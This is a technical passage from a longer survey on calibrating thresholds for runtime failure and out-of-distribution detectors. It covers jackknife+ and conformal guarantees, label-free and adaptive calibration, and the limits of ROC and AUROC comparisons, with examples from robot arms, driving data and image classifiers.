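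*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) introduced a version of this leave-one-out method for prediction intervals, and the same comparison works for detectors. For each recorded run, a detector trained on the other runs scores both that run and the new one. An alarm goes off if the new run scores higher in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n comparisons. The count of such comparisons can only grow as the new run continues, so the alarm can go off before the run ends.

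The older jackknife scores the new run with a detector trained on all n recordings, but the recorded runs' scores come from detectors trained on n − 1. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that the jackknife+ restores the symmetry between the new run and the recorded ones. In practice both methods usually come close to the target rate, but the older one can miss it when small changes in the training data change the model a lot.

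The jackknife+ guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 2α or, for prediction intervals, that the interval contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − 2α. The factor of two comes from a counting argument that compares every pair among all n + 1 runs. For each pair, a detector trained on the other n − 1 runs scores both, and the higher score wins. With 99 recorded successes and α = 5%, the new run raises an alarm if it loses at most four of its 99 comparisons.

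At most nine of the 100 runs can lose four or fewer matches. Ten such runs would play 45 matches among themselves but could lose only 40 in total. Each match has its own detector, so run A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, which allows nine runs to each lose four matches to one another and beat everyone else. If a single detector scored all the runs, only the top five could lose so few. Each of the 100 runs is equally likely to be the new one, so the false-alarm rate is at most 9%.

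*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) notes that the factor of two is unavoidable without further assumptions. A team with 99 successes can still get a limit of 5% by allowing the new run at most two losses, because at most five of the 100 runs can have two or fewer losses.

### Why refitting gives no high-confidence guarantee

These limits are averages over training sets. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, discuss an earlier counterexample by Bian and Barber, which shows how little the average can mean for a single team. For a specially constructed training procedure and data source, both full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ have an error rate of at least 1 − 1/n² with probability at least

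α − 6√(ln n / n)

An error here is an outcome outside the predicted range, which would cause a false alarm in a detector that reacts to such outcomes. With α = 10% and a million training cases, the probability is at least 7.8%, so about eight in 100 workshops would have a detector that stops practically every good run, even though the average guarantee holds. The construction is artificial, but Bian and Barber also found failures with ordinary linear regression when there were about as many measurements as training cases.

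Split calibration avoids this because the detector is fixed before the calibration runs are scored, so the binomial argument applies. With refitting, every run also helps determine the detector.

Liang and Barber prove that stable training restores an approximate high-confidence guarantee. Training is stable in their sense if the predictions hardly change when many training cases, though possibly a small share of the total, are removed or replaced. Some simple methods are stable by design, but most modern models are too complex to analyse. Testing does not solve this, because any test that certifies stability without assumptions has little more power than a random guess.

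Hennhöfer and colleagues nevertheless tried high-confidence corrections with a version of the jackknife+ that trains on random resamples of the data. Over 20 trials, the corrections reduced the share of alarms that were false in the worse trials, but the detectors also caught fewer anomalies. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove a guarantee, and the theorem that would is still missing.

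### Ranges of activity seen in training

Some monitors store the range of values that each neuron in a neural network takes on the training data. They raise an alarm when a new input pushes a neuron outside its range. If the range runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value, no training input can raise an alarm, but this is little evidence of how often new inputs will.

Even if the ranges were set from 500 images that the network had not trained on, a given neuron would have a 2 in 501 chance of going outside its range on a new image. With 1,000 independent neurons, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98%. Dependence between neurons lowers this chance by an unknown amount, as it does between the steps of a run. The ranges also give no guarantee about missed failures, since a network can give a wrong answer while every neuron stays within its range.

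*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) builds on a monitor that checks whether each neuron's value is within about two standard deviations of its mean. If the values are normally distributed, this range covers about 95% of them. But an image rarely has all its neurons in range, and even training images often have some outside it. The earlier monitor therefore allowed a certain share of neurons to be out of range, and its designers set that share by hand to give a false-alarm rate similar to another monitor's.

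To replace this manual setting, Hashemi and colleagues calculated the ranges from 500 training images. They scored each new image by its share of neurons out of range, then ranked that score against the scores of 100 separate calibration images. This comparison with held-out data linked the score to a false-alarm rate. Their ranking leaves out the "+ 1" for the new image, so the rate can slightly exceed its target.

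### Calibration without labels

Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, consider a team that has new inputs but not the correct answers. For a classifier, conformal prediction normally returns a set of possible labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. They calculate the calibration scores from the classifier's own predicted labels instead. If the classifier is wrong in at most a share β of cases, the set contains the true label with probability at least

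1 − α − β

The result follows because, by the ranking argument, the predicted label of a new case is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, and that label is wrong with probability at most β. The published proof instead uses a claim about the two thresholds that can be false when β is larger than α. A detector that raises an alarm when the true label turns out to be outside the set would have a false-alarm rate of up to α + β.

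Their example uses height and weight to assign people to four classes, defined by sex and whether they are overweight. With α = 5% and 1,000 labelled calibration cases, the set contained the true class for 95.1% of 3,000 test cases. With predicted labels, the set contained the true class for 86.8%, above the guaranteed minimum of 83.7%.

The guarantee is weak given the information it requires. In the example, the researchers used the true labels of the 1,000 calibration cases to estimate the classifier's accuracy at 88.7%, so always using its top prediction would have done slightly better. A class needed a predicted probability of at least 57.5% to enter the set, so no set could contain more than one class.

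*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that monitors a classifier's performance on batches of inputs. D3M samples many plausible versions of the classifier's last layer and measures how often each version disagrees with the main prediction. A batch's score is the highest of these disagreement rates. Before deployment, D3M computes the score for many random batches of held-out validation data. It then raises an alarm when a new batch scores above the 1 − α quantile of those scores.

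The deployed monitor needs no labels, and no stored data beyond a list of disagreement rates computed before deployment on batches from a held-out validation set. Drawing more batches from that set lengthens the list but adds no information about normal inputs, so the threshold is unreliable if the set is small.

With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected deterioration in 69% of cases on heart-disease records, 74% on everyday photographs and 99% on tissue images. An earlier method, Detectron, detected it in 82%, 83% and 96%. The D3M averages include only runs in which the false-alarm rate was below its limit, so they cannot show how reliably the method keeps to that limit. In a test on hospital data, D3M raised no alarms when the patient data changed over the years without much reducing the classifier's performance, whereas monitors that measure only the change in the data raised many.

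### A known limit on the share of failures

Unlabelled runs can give a real guarantee if the team knows that at most a certain share of them fail. Let π be that share. Even if every run above the threshold is a success,

FPR ≤ (share of all runs above the threshold) / (1 − π)

If at most 10% of runs fail, a threshold that 4.5% of all runs exceed has an FPR of at most 5%, whatever the failures' scores are. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives a guarantee of this kind. With the paper's margin for sampling error, a finite threshold at 95% confidence requires about 800 runs. The order-statistic rule requires only 66 unlabelled runs with a limit of 4.5%, compared with 59 confirmed successes.

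However, the detector misses failures because failures among the recordings raise the threshold. Suppose exactly 10% of runs fail and the score separates them perfectly from successes. With 66 recordings and the highest score as the threshold, the detector catches about 15% of new failures on average. With unlimited recordings it would catch 45%, since alarms in 4.5% of all runs can cover at most 45% of the failures.

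*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for a detector that ranks new forecasting errors among past ones. If up to 10% of the past data are anomalies, an error that only 2% of normal cases would exceed can rank as low as the top 12%. A detector that flags only the top 5% would then miss it.

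### Drifted successes and new failures

Without a known limit, a detector might treat its own verdicts as labels and keep a growing memory of cases it considers abnormal. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested such detectors on streams in which outliers arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the cases. Between bursts, the detectors stored normal cases as abnormal, which made similar normal cases look abnormal too. More than 90% of the stored cases ended up being normal, and the AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than without updates.

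The paper, a July 2026 preprint, proposes CDC, a method that adjusts the threshold without deciding which cases are normal. CDC first ranks the recent scores against the training scores. If nothing has changed, about half of the recent scores should fall below the training median. If only 440 of 1,000 do, CDC estimates that 12% of the recent cases are outliers, and a margin for chance raises this estimate to about 20%. For a 10% target, CDC would then set the threshold so that 8% of recent cases exceed it, but a second margin reduces this share to about 4%.

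Upward drift in normal scores also moves normal cases out of the lower half. CDC counts these as outliers and sets a higher threshold, which keeps false alarms down. The estimate can be too low if many outliers look normal and there is little drift, and the team cannot check this without labels.

The main test covered 1,695 simulated streams in which thresholds from training data clearly produced too many false alarms. CDC's average false-alarm rate was 4.2% and its highest was 7.5%, both below the 10% target. In the median case, it caught 67% as many outliers as a threshold set with labelled test data. The paper's single author has not yet released the code.

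The paper compares two situations to show that CDC's losses are partly unavoidable. In the first, all runs are successes, but their scores have drifted upwards. In the second, the successes have not changed, but a share π of runs are failures whose scores have the same distribution as the top share α of success scores. The amount of drift can be chosen so that the unlabelled scores have the same distribution in both, so any rule that sees only these scores must choose its threshold in the same way in both.

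With α = 5% and π = 10%, 14.5% of runs are above the old 5% threshold in either situation. These are the 10% that fail plus 5% of the remaining 90%, or in the first situation simply the drifted successes. To keep the FPR within 5% if they are all successes, the rule can raise an alarm in only 5 of every 14.5. If the other situation is the true one, it catches the same proportion of the failures:

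TPR ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π)) = 0.05 / 0.145 ≈ 0.34

This ceiling applies to rules without labels that must keep the FPR within 5% under the drift in the first situation, and it limits their TPR in the second. It does not limit the TPR for every kind of failure. If the failures score higher than all successes, a similar argument gives a looser ceiling of α/π, provided that the rule has to allow for any upward drift:

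| Share of runs that fail | Highest TPR, failures score like the top 5% of successes | Highest TPR, failures score above all successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 100% |
| 5% | 51% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |

In the second situation, the score still separates failures from successes well, since the old threshold would catch every failure at an FPR of 5%. The problem is that the rule cannot confirm without labels that this threshold is still valid. A few labels would nearly settle the question. With 10% failures, about 69% of the runs above the old threshold are failures, so the chance that five randomly chosen runs from this group are all successes is only 0.3%.

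### Learning from later outcomes

If the team eventually learns the outcome of every run, it can correct the threshold as it goes. The best-known method is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. As Jun and Ohn describe it, the method changes its working error level after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errorₜ)

Here α is the target, γ is the step size, and errorₜ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. To control missed failures, the team applies the update after each failed run and sets the threshold so that a share αₜ of past failures would have gone undetected. With a 5% target and γ = 0.01, each missed failure lowers αₜ by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the detector more sensitive. Each caught failure raises αₜ by 0.05 points, so it takes 19 catches to offset one miss.

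Adding up the updates over T failures gives

average miss rate = α + (α₁ − αT₊₁) / (γT)

The level αₜ cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the detector always raises an alarm when αₜ is below 0 and never does when αₜ is above 1. If αₜ starts at 5%, the average miss rate over T failures is therefore within 96/T of the target. This is 9.6 percentage points for 1,000 failures and about one point for 10,000.

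The guarantee holds without any assumption about the data, even exchangeability, but it covers only the long-run average. The detector could miss every failure for a week and still meet the target by missing fewer later. A detector with a useless score would also meet the target, by switching between constant alarms and none. Jun and Ohn add that the threshold adapts slowly with a small step size and can oscillate with a large one. Their method uses the leave-one-out formula to recalculate all past errors with the latest model, and its prediction intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods.

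Later outcomes also supply new successes for ordinary calibration, and a team can give recent ones more weight. When the distribution of successful runs drifts, this can lower the bound that Barber and colleagues prove on the error rate. Suppose the runs are independent and their distribution shifts by a total variation distance of 0.1 percentage points per run. With a 5% target and 100 equally weighted successes, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 15%. If each run counts 4% less than the one after it, the bound is 9.5%. The bound requires weights fixed in advance, so it does not directly cover the method of Martinez Gil and colleagues, which learns them from past scores.

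Adaptive conformal inference fails if nobody reports the missed failures. For example, a cup that cracks a minute after the arm lets go may never appear in the records. αₜ then updates only after caught failures, and each update raises it and makes the detector less sensitive. With the settings above, αₜ reaches 100% after 1,900 caught failures. The true miss rate rises towards 100% while the recorded rate stays at zero.

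Partial reporting causes a smaller error. If people report a share r of the missed failures, the updates balance when the true miss rate is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95r)

This is 9.5% if they report half of the misses and 21% if they report a fifth. The same problem affects false alarms in the opposite direction, because stopping the arm hides the run's outcome. If the team counts every alarm as correct, the method keeps lowering the threshold until the arm stops in every run.

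To avoid both problems, a team could update the threshold using only a random tenth of its runs and check each of these closely, whether or not there was an alarm. In these runs, the arm would continue after an alarm where safe, to show whether it would have failed. The long-run guarantee then holds for the checked runs, which represent the others because they were chosen at random. But the threshold adapts only a tenth as fast, and an arm that fails in 1% of its runs would supply one checked failure per 1,000 runs.

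## Comparing detectors with ROC curves

A guarantee applies to one threshold, but papers that propose a new score usually compare it with others across all thresholds. They use the ROC curve and the area under it (AUROC), which measure how well a score separates failures from successes. A team cannot use either to determine whether a particular threshold keeps the error rate within its limit.

### What the area measures

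The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) uses the same definition for monitors of image recognition. Suppose three failed runs of the cup-placing arm have highest scores of 6, 12 and 25, and four successful runs have 3, 5, 8 and 10. The failed run has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

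We can see why this is also an area by using each successful run's score in turn as the threshold. The TPR is 100% at the first two thresholds and 67% at the other two, which again averages 83%. With many runs, these thresholds spread the FPR evenly from 0 to 100%, so the AUROC is the average TPR over all possible FPRs, which equals the area under the ROC curve.

Half of that average is taken over FPRs above 50%, which no operator would accept. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated two scores whose ranking by AUROC reverses at low FPRs. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in one class, which we can treat as the successes. In the other class, the failures, both have a mean of 1, but the variance is 1 for the first score and 6 for the second. These distributions imply an AUROC of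 0.76 for the first score and 0.65 for the second. But at an FPR of 5%, the first catches only 26% of failures, while the second catches 40%. The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 16%.

### Choosing a point on the curve

A common way to pick a threshold is to take the point on the curve farthest from the diagonal. The vertical distance from the diagonal is TPR − FPR, so this point has the lowest sum of FPR and FNR. Farid and colleagues used it to find the best threshold for each detector on the nuPlan driving data. The PPV column is again calculated from the measured rates and the 3.5% share of positives:

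| Detector | AUROC | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-quantile | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Partial degradation test | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% | 16% |
| Uniform degradation test | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% | 23% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% | 15% |
| Reachability | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Likelihood | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% | 6% |

The time-to-collision detector raises an alarm when current speeds and headings would soon lead to a collision. The likelihood detector raises one when another road user does something the predictor had given a low probability, whether or not that action affects the car. The likelihood detector's poor result supports comparing costs instead of positions.

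At its best point, the p-quantile detector caught about 83 of the 90 positive horizons and raised about 208 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms were real. With the data-free threshold for a low FNR, the PPV was 43%. The point farthest from the diagonal therefore isn't the best one for every purpose. For a share p of failures, the average cost of errors per run is

p × FNR × (cost of a missed failure) + (1 − p) × FPR × (cost of a false alarm)

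Minimizing the sum of FPR and FNR minimizes total harm only if a missed failure does (1 − p)/p times as much harm as a false alarm, where p is the failure rate. That ratio is about 28 when 3.5% of cases are failures and 99 when 1% are. Moving from the data-free threshold to the point with the lowest sum catches about five more failures and adds about 104 false alarms, or 19 for each extra failure caught. A team that would accept fewer than 19 false alarms to catch one more failure should prefer the data-free threshold.

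Finding the best point also required hand-made labels for all 2,568 horizons. A team that needs a data-free threshold doesn't have such labels, so the best point is useful only as a benchmark for how much the formula loses by not using data. The loss is small by Farid and colleagues' measure, the perpendicular distance from the diagonal, which is 0.58 for the data-free FNR setting and 0.59 for the best point.

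The comparison has two weaknesses. Farid and colleagues chose the best point and measured its error rates on the same horizons, so those rates look slightly better than they would on new horizons. They also needed the labels to see which of their two data-free settings was close to the best point. The FPR setting, whose bound is equally valid, is only 0.48 from the diagonal.

### How much 90 failures can show

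An FNR of 7.9% means that the detector missed about seven of 90 positive horizons. If the horizons were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.079 × 0.921 / 90) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 15%. Farid and colleagues report ±0.7 points, but this describes the variation over five repeated trials. It is smaller than the effect of a single horizon, which is 1.1 points, so the trials probably reused the same labelled horizons and drew new predictions. Repeating the detector on the same 90 failures cannot show how it would do on 90 others. The true uncertainty is likely to be even larger than 2.8 points, because horizons from the same driving scenario are related.

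The AUROCs have the same problem. The reported variation for the p-quantile detector is ±0.002, while a standard approximation for this number of cases gives a standard error of about 0.017. The detector's lead over the partial degradation test is 0.014, and the AUROCs alone are not enough to confirm it. A paired test might, because both detectors scored the same horizons and some of the chance variation cancels out in the difference. The lead over the likelihood detector, 0.253, is far too large to be due to chance.

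The FPRs are much more certain because they are based on about 2,478 negative horizons. The standard error for the p-quantile detector is about 0.6 points. At its own best point, the partial degradation test raised about 250 more false alarms and missed about two fewer failures. The extra false alarms are well established, but a difference of two failures could easily be due to chance.

Farid and colleagues suggest that the shortage of positive horizons biased the detectors towards a low FPR and a high FNR. But each rate is calculated within its own class, so having few positives makes the FNR less certain without pushing it up or down. Chance can't explain why the setting with a 5% limit on the FNR missed 13.9% of positive horizons either. If its true FNR were 5%, it would miss 12 or more out of 90 only about 0.2% of the time, assuming independence. The mismatch with the labellers' idea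 of a failure remains the better explanation.

### Why the area cannot test a guarantee

The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the highest scores in successful runs follow a standard normal distribution and a formula puts the threshold at 1.645, for an FPR of 5%. Doubling every score keeps the order the same, so the ROC curve and the AUROC don't change, but the FPR at 1.645 rises to 21%.

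If every score doubled, a conformal threshold would double too, because it is computed from recorded runs scored by the same program. A threshold from a formula would not change. Doubling the scores also leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the AUROC is least informative about data-free thresholds, which depend most on the scores having the right scale.

Two thresholds on the same score can also give very different FPRs, which AUROC can't show because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG for a 20% limit. On unseen tasks, the average FPR was 15.5% with Learn-then-Test, counting only the splits where it returned a threshold, and 37.2% with the constant conformal threshold, counting all splits.

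A good ranking doesn't ensure a useful threshold either. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) examined classifiers that set aside their least confident cases for an analyst. In nine of 16 comparisons, setting cases aside lowered the F1 score on the cases that remained, because it removed correct detections faster than errors.

To test a guarantee, researchers have to compare target rates with actual ones:

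1. Choose a target rate, draw a calibration set and calculate the threshold.
2. Measure the detector's error rate on a large number of new runs.
3. Repeat this with many calibration sets, and then with other targets.
4. For an average-case guarantee, compare the average error rate with the target. For a high-confidence guarantee, count how often the error rate exceeds the target and compare that share with δ.

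Tong and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the true error rates. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, with normally distributed scores and class means two standard deviations apart. The score and its true ROC curve were the same for every dataset, with an AUROC of 0.92. For each dataset they chose the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5%, as someone reading a threshold off an ROC curve would. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of the datasets. Averaging the FPR over five parts of the data, as in cross-validation, did not help. With the order-statistic rule at 95% confidence, the true FPR was above 5% in no more than 5% of the datasets, which is the share the rule permits.

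A data-free threshold has no calibration set to redraw, so researchers have to test it by varying the conditions. For the p-quantile detector, they could change the predictor, the planner and the city, and set the bound to several values, such as 1%, 5% and 20%. If the actual error rates rose and fell with the bounds and stayed below them, a team could trust the formula under similar conditions. The nuPlan study used one predictor and one target for each error rate.

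### Confidence bands and partial areas

An ordinary ROC curve plots measured rates. Tong and colleagues proposed the NP-ROC band, a version whose horizontal axis shows the FPR limit that a threshold can guarantee with high confidence. To build one, they train the score on half of the data from each class and sort the scores of the held-out successes. They treat each of these scores as a possible threshold and use the order-statistic rule in reverse to find the lowest FPR limit that the threshold meets with confidence 1 − δ. They then use the held-out failures to compute lower and upper bounds on the TPR at that threshold.

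Suppose that, at one threshold, the arm's detector raises an alarm in 4 of 100 held-out successes and 36 of 40 held-out failures. On an ordinary ROC curve, this threshold is a point at an FPR of 4% and a TPR of 90%. With δ = 5% and exact binomial bounds, it becomes a vertical line at an FPR limit of 8.9%, running from a TPR of 79% to 97%. The lines for all thresholds form the band.

One detector is clearly better at a given FPR limit if its lower bound on the TPR is above the other's upper bound. In the simulation with unequal variances, the score with the lower AUROC was better for limits under 5%, according to the bands. In data on 498 tumour samples, the bands for two classifiers overlapped so much that neither was clearly better at any limit. The nuPlan comparison between the two best detectors might look similar.

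The band's confidence level of at least 1 − 2δ holds for one limit chosen in advance, so it does not apply if a team looks at the whole band and then picks the limit where its favourite detector does best. Like the order-statistic rule, the band assumes independent cases from an unchanging source.

A simpler refinement is the partial area, which averages the TPR only over FPRs that an operator might accept. Over FPRs up to 5%, the simulated score with equal variances has an average TPR of 16% and the other has 33%, so the ranking reverses. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) uses only one point, the TPR at a low FPR on ordinary safe conversations.

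When the FPR range is narrower, the result depends on fewer successes. In nuPlan, the result for FPRs up to 1% depends on the 25 or so highest-scoring negative horizons. With 80 recorded successes, one false alarm gives an FPR of 1.25%, so the data provide almost no information about the range below 1%.

### When failures are rare

A precision–recall curve plots precision (the PPV) against recall (the TPR). *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* recommends the area under this curve over the AUROC when one class is much more common than the other. In nuPlan, the p-quantile detector's best point looks excellent on the ROC curve because it is near the top left corner. The precision–recall curve shows that the same point has a precision of 28%, which means most of the alarms are false.

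However, precision changes with the share of failures in the test data. If half of the nuPlan horizons had been positive, the same FPR and FNR would have given a precision of 92%. Researchers often record extra failures on purpose, and a precision–recall curve from such data is far too optimistic for normal operation. Before using the curve, a team should recalculate each precision from the FPR and TPR with the share of failures it expects in use. Areas under precision–recall curves are not comparable between datasets with different shares of failures, because a useless score has a precision equal to that share.

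### Alarms that come in time

An ordinary ROC curve gives a detector full credit for an alarm after the cup has already broken. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore plot the early TPR, which leaves out late alarms, against the FPR. They average it over FPRs up to 40%, because they consider a detector with more false alarms impractical:

early-detection score = (1 / 0.4) × area under the early-TPR curve from FPR 0 to 0.4

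A perfect detector scores 100%. A detector that raises an alarm at the start of randomly chosen runs has an early TPR equal to its FPR, so it scores 20%.

The comparison covers VLA-TuG and eight other detectors. SAFE-LSTM and SAFE-MLP are neural networks that also read the policy's internal activity, but they learn from every step of a failed run, including steps after the failure. SAFE-LSTM has a memory of earlier steps, and SAFE-MLP is a simpler network. The Mahalanobis detector measures, without a neural network, whether the internal activity is closer to that of failed or successful training runs. The table shows scores in percent for seen and unseen tasks. LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-X are collections of simulated tasks, and π0.5 and GR00T are robot policies.

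| Test | VLA-TuG, seen / unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen / unseen | SAFE-MLP, seen / unseen | Mahalanobis, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 / 47.9 | 75.5 / 34.9 | 74.1 / 39.9 | 85.7 / 40.2 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 / 47.4 | 74.1 / 51.2 | 62.9 / 39.2 | 70.7 / 29.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 / 40.2 | 64.6 / 40.4 | 59.3 / 42.3 | 69.6 / 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0 / 47.0 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 53.7 / 46.2 | 64.4 / 22.3 |
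| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 / 39.0 | 62.5 / 30.1 | 56.8 / 23.5 | 71.2 / 15.9 |
| Real robot | 47.6 / 25.8 | 44.5 / 25.1 | 40.1 / 20.2 | 43.0 / 19.6 |

VLA-TuG had the highest score on unseen tasks in four of the six tests. Podolinsky and colleagues report relative improvements over SAFE-LSTM of 14% for new combinations and 30% for new skills, which correspond to 5.8 and 8.9 percentage points. SAFE-MLP came closer on new combinations, scoring only 0.8 points less than VLA-TuG. On the real robot, the best score on unseen tasks was 25.8%, not far above the 20% for random alarms.

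A detector's score on seen tasks is a poor guide to its score on unseen ones. In the test of new skills, the Mahalanobis detector scored 71.2% on seen tasks, the highest of all nine detectors, but 15.9% on the new skills. An alarm at the first step counts as early, so a detector can score well on seen tasks by learning which ones the policy usually fails. That knowledge doesn't help on new tasks, which may explain part of the drop.

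STAC, which compares consecutive plans and needs no training, scored between 21% and 26% on the seen LIBERO-X tasks. It had done much better in tests that accept an alarm at any point in a failed run, so late alarms may partly explain the low scores.

The early-detection score also depends on the failure times that the Gemini model assigned. Podolinsky and colleagues checked this by moving every failure time later, which turns some late alarms into early ones. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, a shift of two seconds added 2.1 to 2.4 points to VLA-TuG's score and 3.5 to 4.0 points to SAFE-LSTM's, without changing VLA-TuG's rank. On the real robot, a shift of one second put SAFE-LSTM ahead.

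### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

A ROC curve depends on which cases count as positive. In out-of-distribution detection, the positives are unfamiliar inputs, but for a failure detector they should be the monitored component's errors.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 90 of 900 familiar images and all 100 unfamiliar ones. A detector that flags exactly the unfamiliar images has an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC for detecting errors is only 0.76, because it catches 100 of the 190 errors and gives the other 90 the same score as correct answers. A second detector could be worse at recognising unfamiliar images and still be better at finding errors.

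Guérin and colleagues tested whether this happens with real detectors. They compared six of them in 54 combinations of dataset and classifier, once on detecting unfamiliar inputs and once on detecting errors, with a statistical test for each pair of detectors. The two comparisons gave different results. Outside-the-Box, which stores the ranges of the network's internal activity, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out on unfamiliar inputs. ReAct, a technique that limits extreme activity in the network, helped more visibly with errors than with unfamiliar inputs. For the detectors that needed a threshold, the researchers used the one with the best F1 score on the test data, which a team could not have found without labels.

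They also found that the definition of a positive matters in training. When they fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box only to training images the classifier got right, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and average precision stayed at 68%.

Recent studies mostly agree that the two tasks are different. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same image classifier and analysed correctly and incorrectly classified images separately. The simplest detector, which uses the classifier's highest class probability as a confidence score, gave scores that depended strongly on whether the classification was correct. A benchmark of unfamiliar inputs penalises this behaviour because it counts an alarm on a familiar but misclassified image as a false alarm, although a safety engineer would want that alarm.

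*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that two detectors suited different tasks on recordings of brain activity. One models the recordings without using the classifier, and its scores were weak predictors of which familiar recordings the classifier would get wrong. The other, the classifier's own confidence, tracked errors on familiar recordings except at the highest confidence levels, but was unsuitable for recognising unfamiliar ones. Detecting unfamiliar recordings was still valuable, because the classifier's accuracy on them fell almost to chance.

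*Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) compares out-of-distribution detection scores by how well they do when the reference data changes, and then by how well they find misclassified images. The second ranking almost exactly reverses the first. This is another case where the choice of positives decides which score ranks highest, though it doesn't directly repeat Guérin and colleagues' test, because the paper's main criterion is the stability of verdicts.

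A similar distinction applies to language models. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) calculates one AUROC for how well an internal signal detects errors and another for how well it predicts which errors will make the final answer wrong. A signal that reacts equally to all errors, whether or not the model recovers from them, can have a perfect AUROC for detection and still be useless for predicting a wrong answer.

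In its review of earlier work, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes that complicated scores rarely outperform simple confidence scores at catching errors. It also cites a benchmark on medical images in which no score was best in every setting once conditions changed. A team therefore has to compare detectors on its own component's errors, under conditions like those it expects in use.

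In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) propose that detectors that use the monitored model's internal activity or output should be tested against whether the model's predictions are correct. They reserve the term out-of-distribution monitoring for detectors that use only the input. For a system that finds runways in camera images during landing, they measure the dangerous images a monitor rejects, the dangerous images it accepts and the safe images it rejects. An image is dangerous if the system misses the runway or marks one in the wrong place.

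Using both kinds of detector together is a natural response. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) gives each detector its own score and threshold and proposes measures for the pair. The study of brain recordings suggests referring a case to a human expert when either detector raises an alarm. When either score can raise the alarm, the limit on the overall false-alarm rate is the sum of the two detectors' limits.
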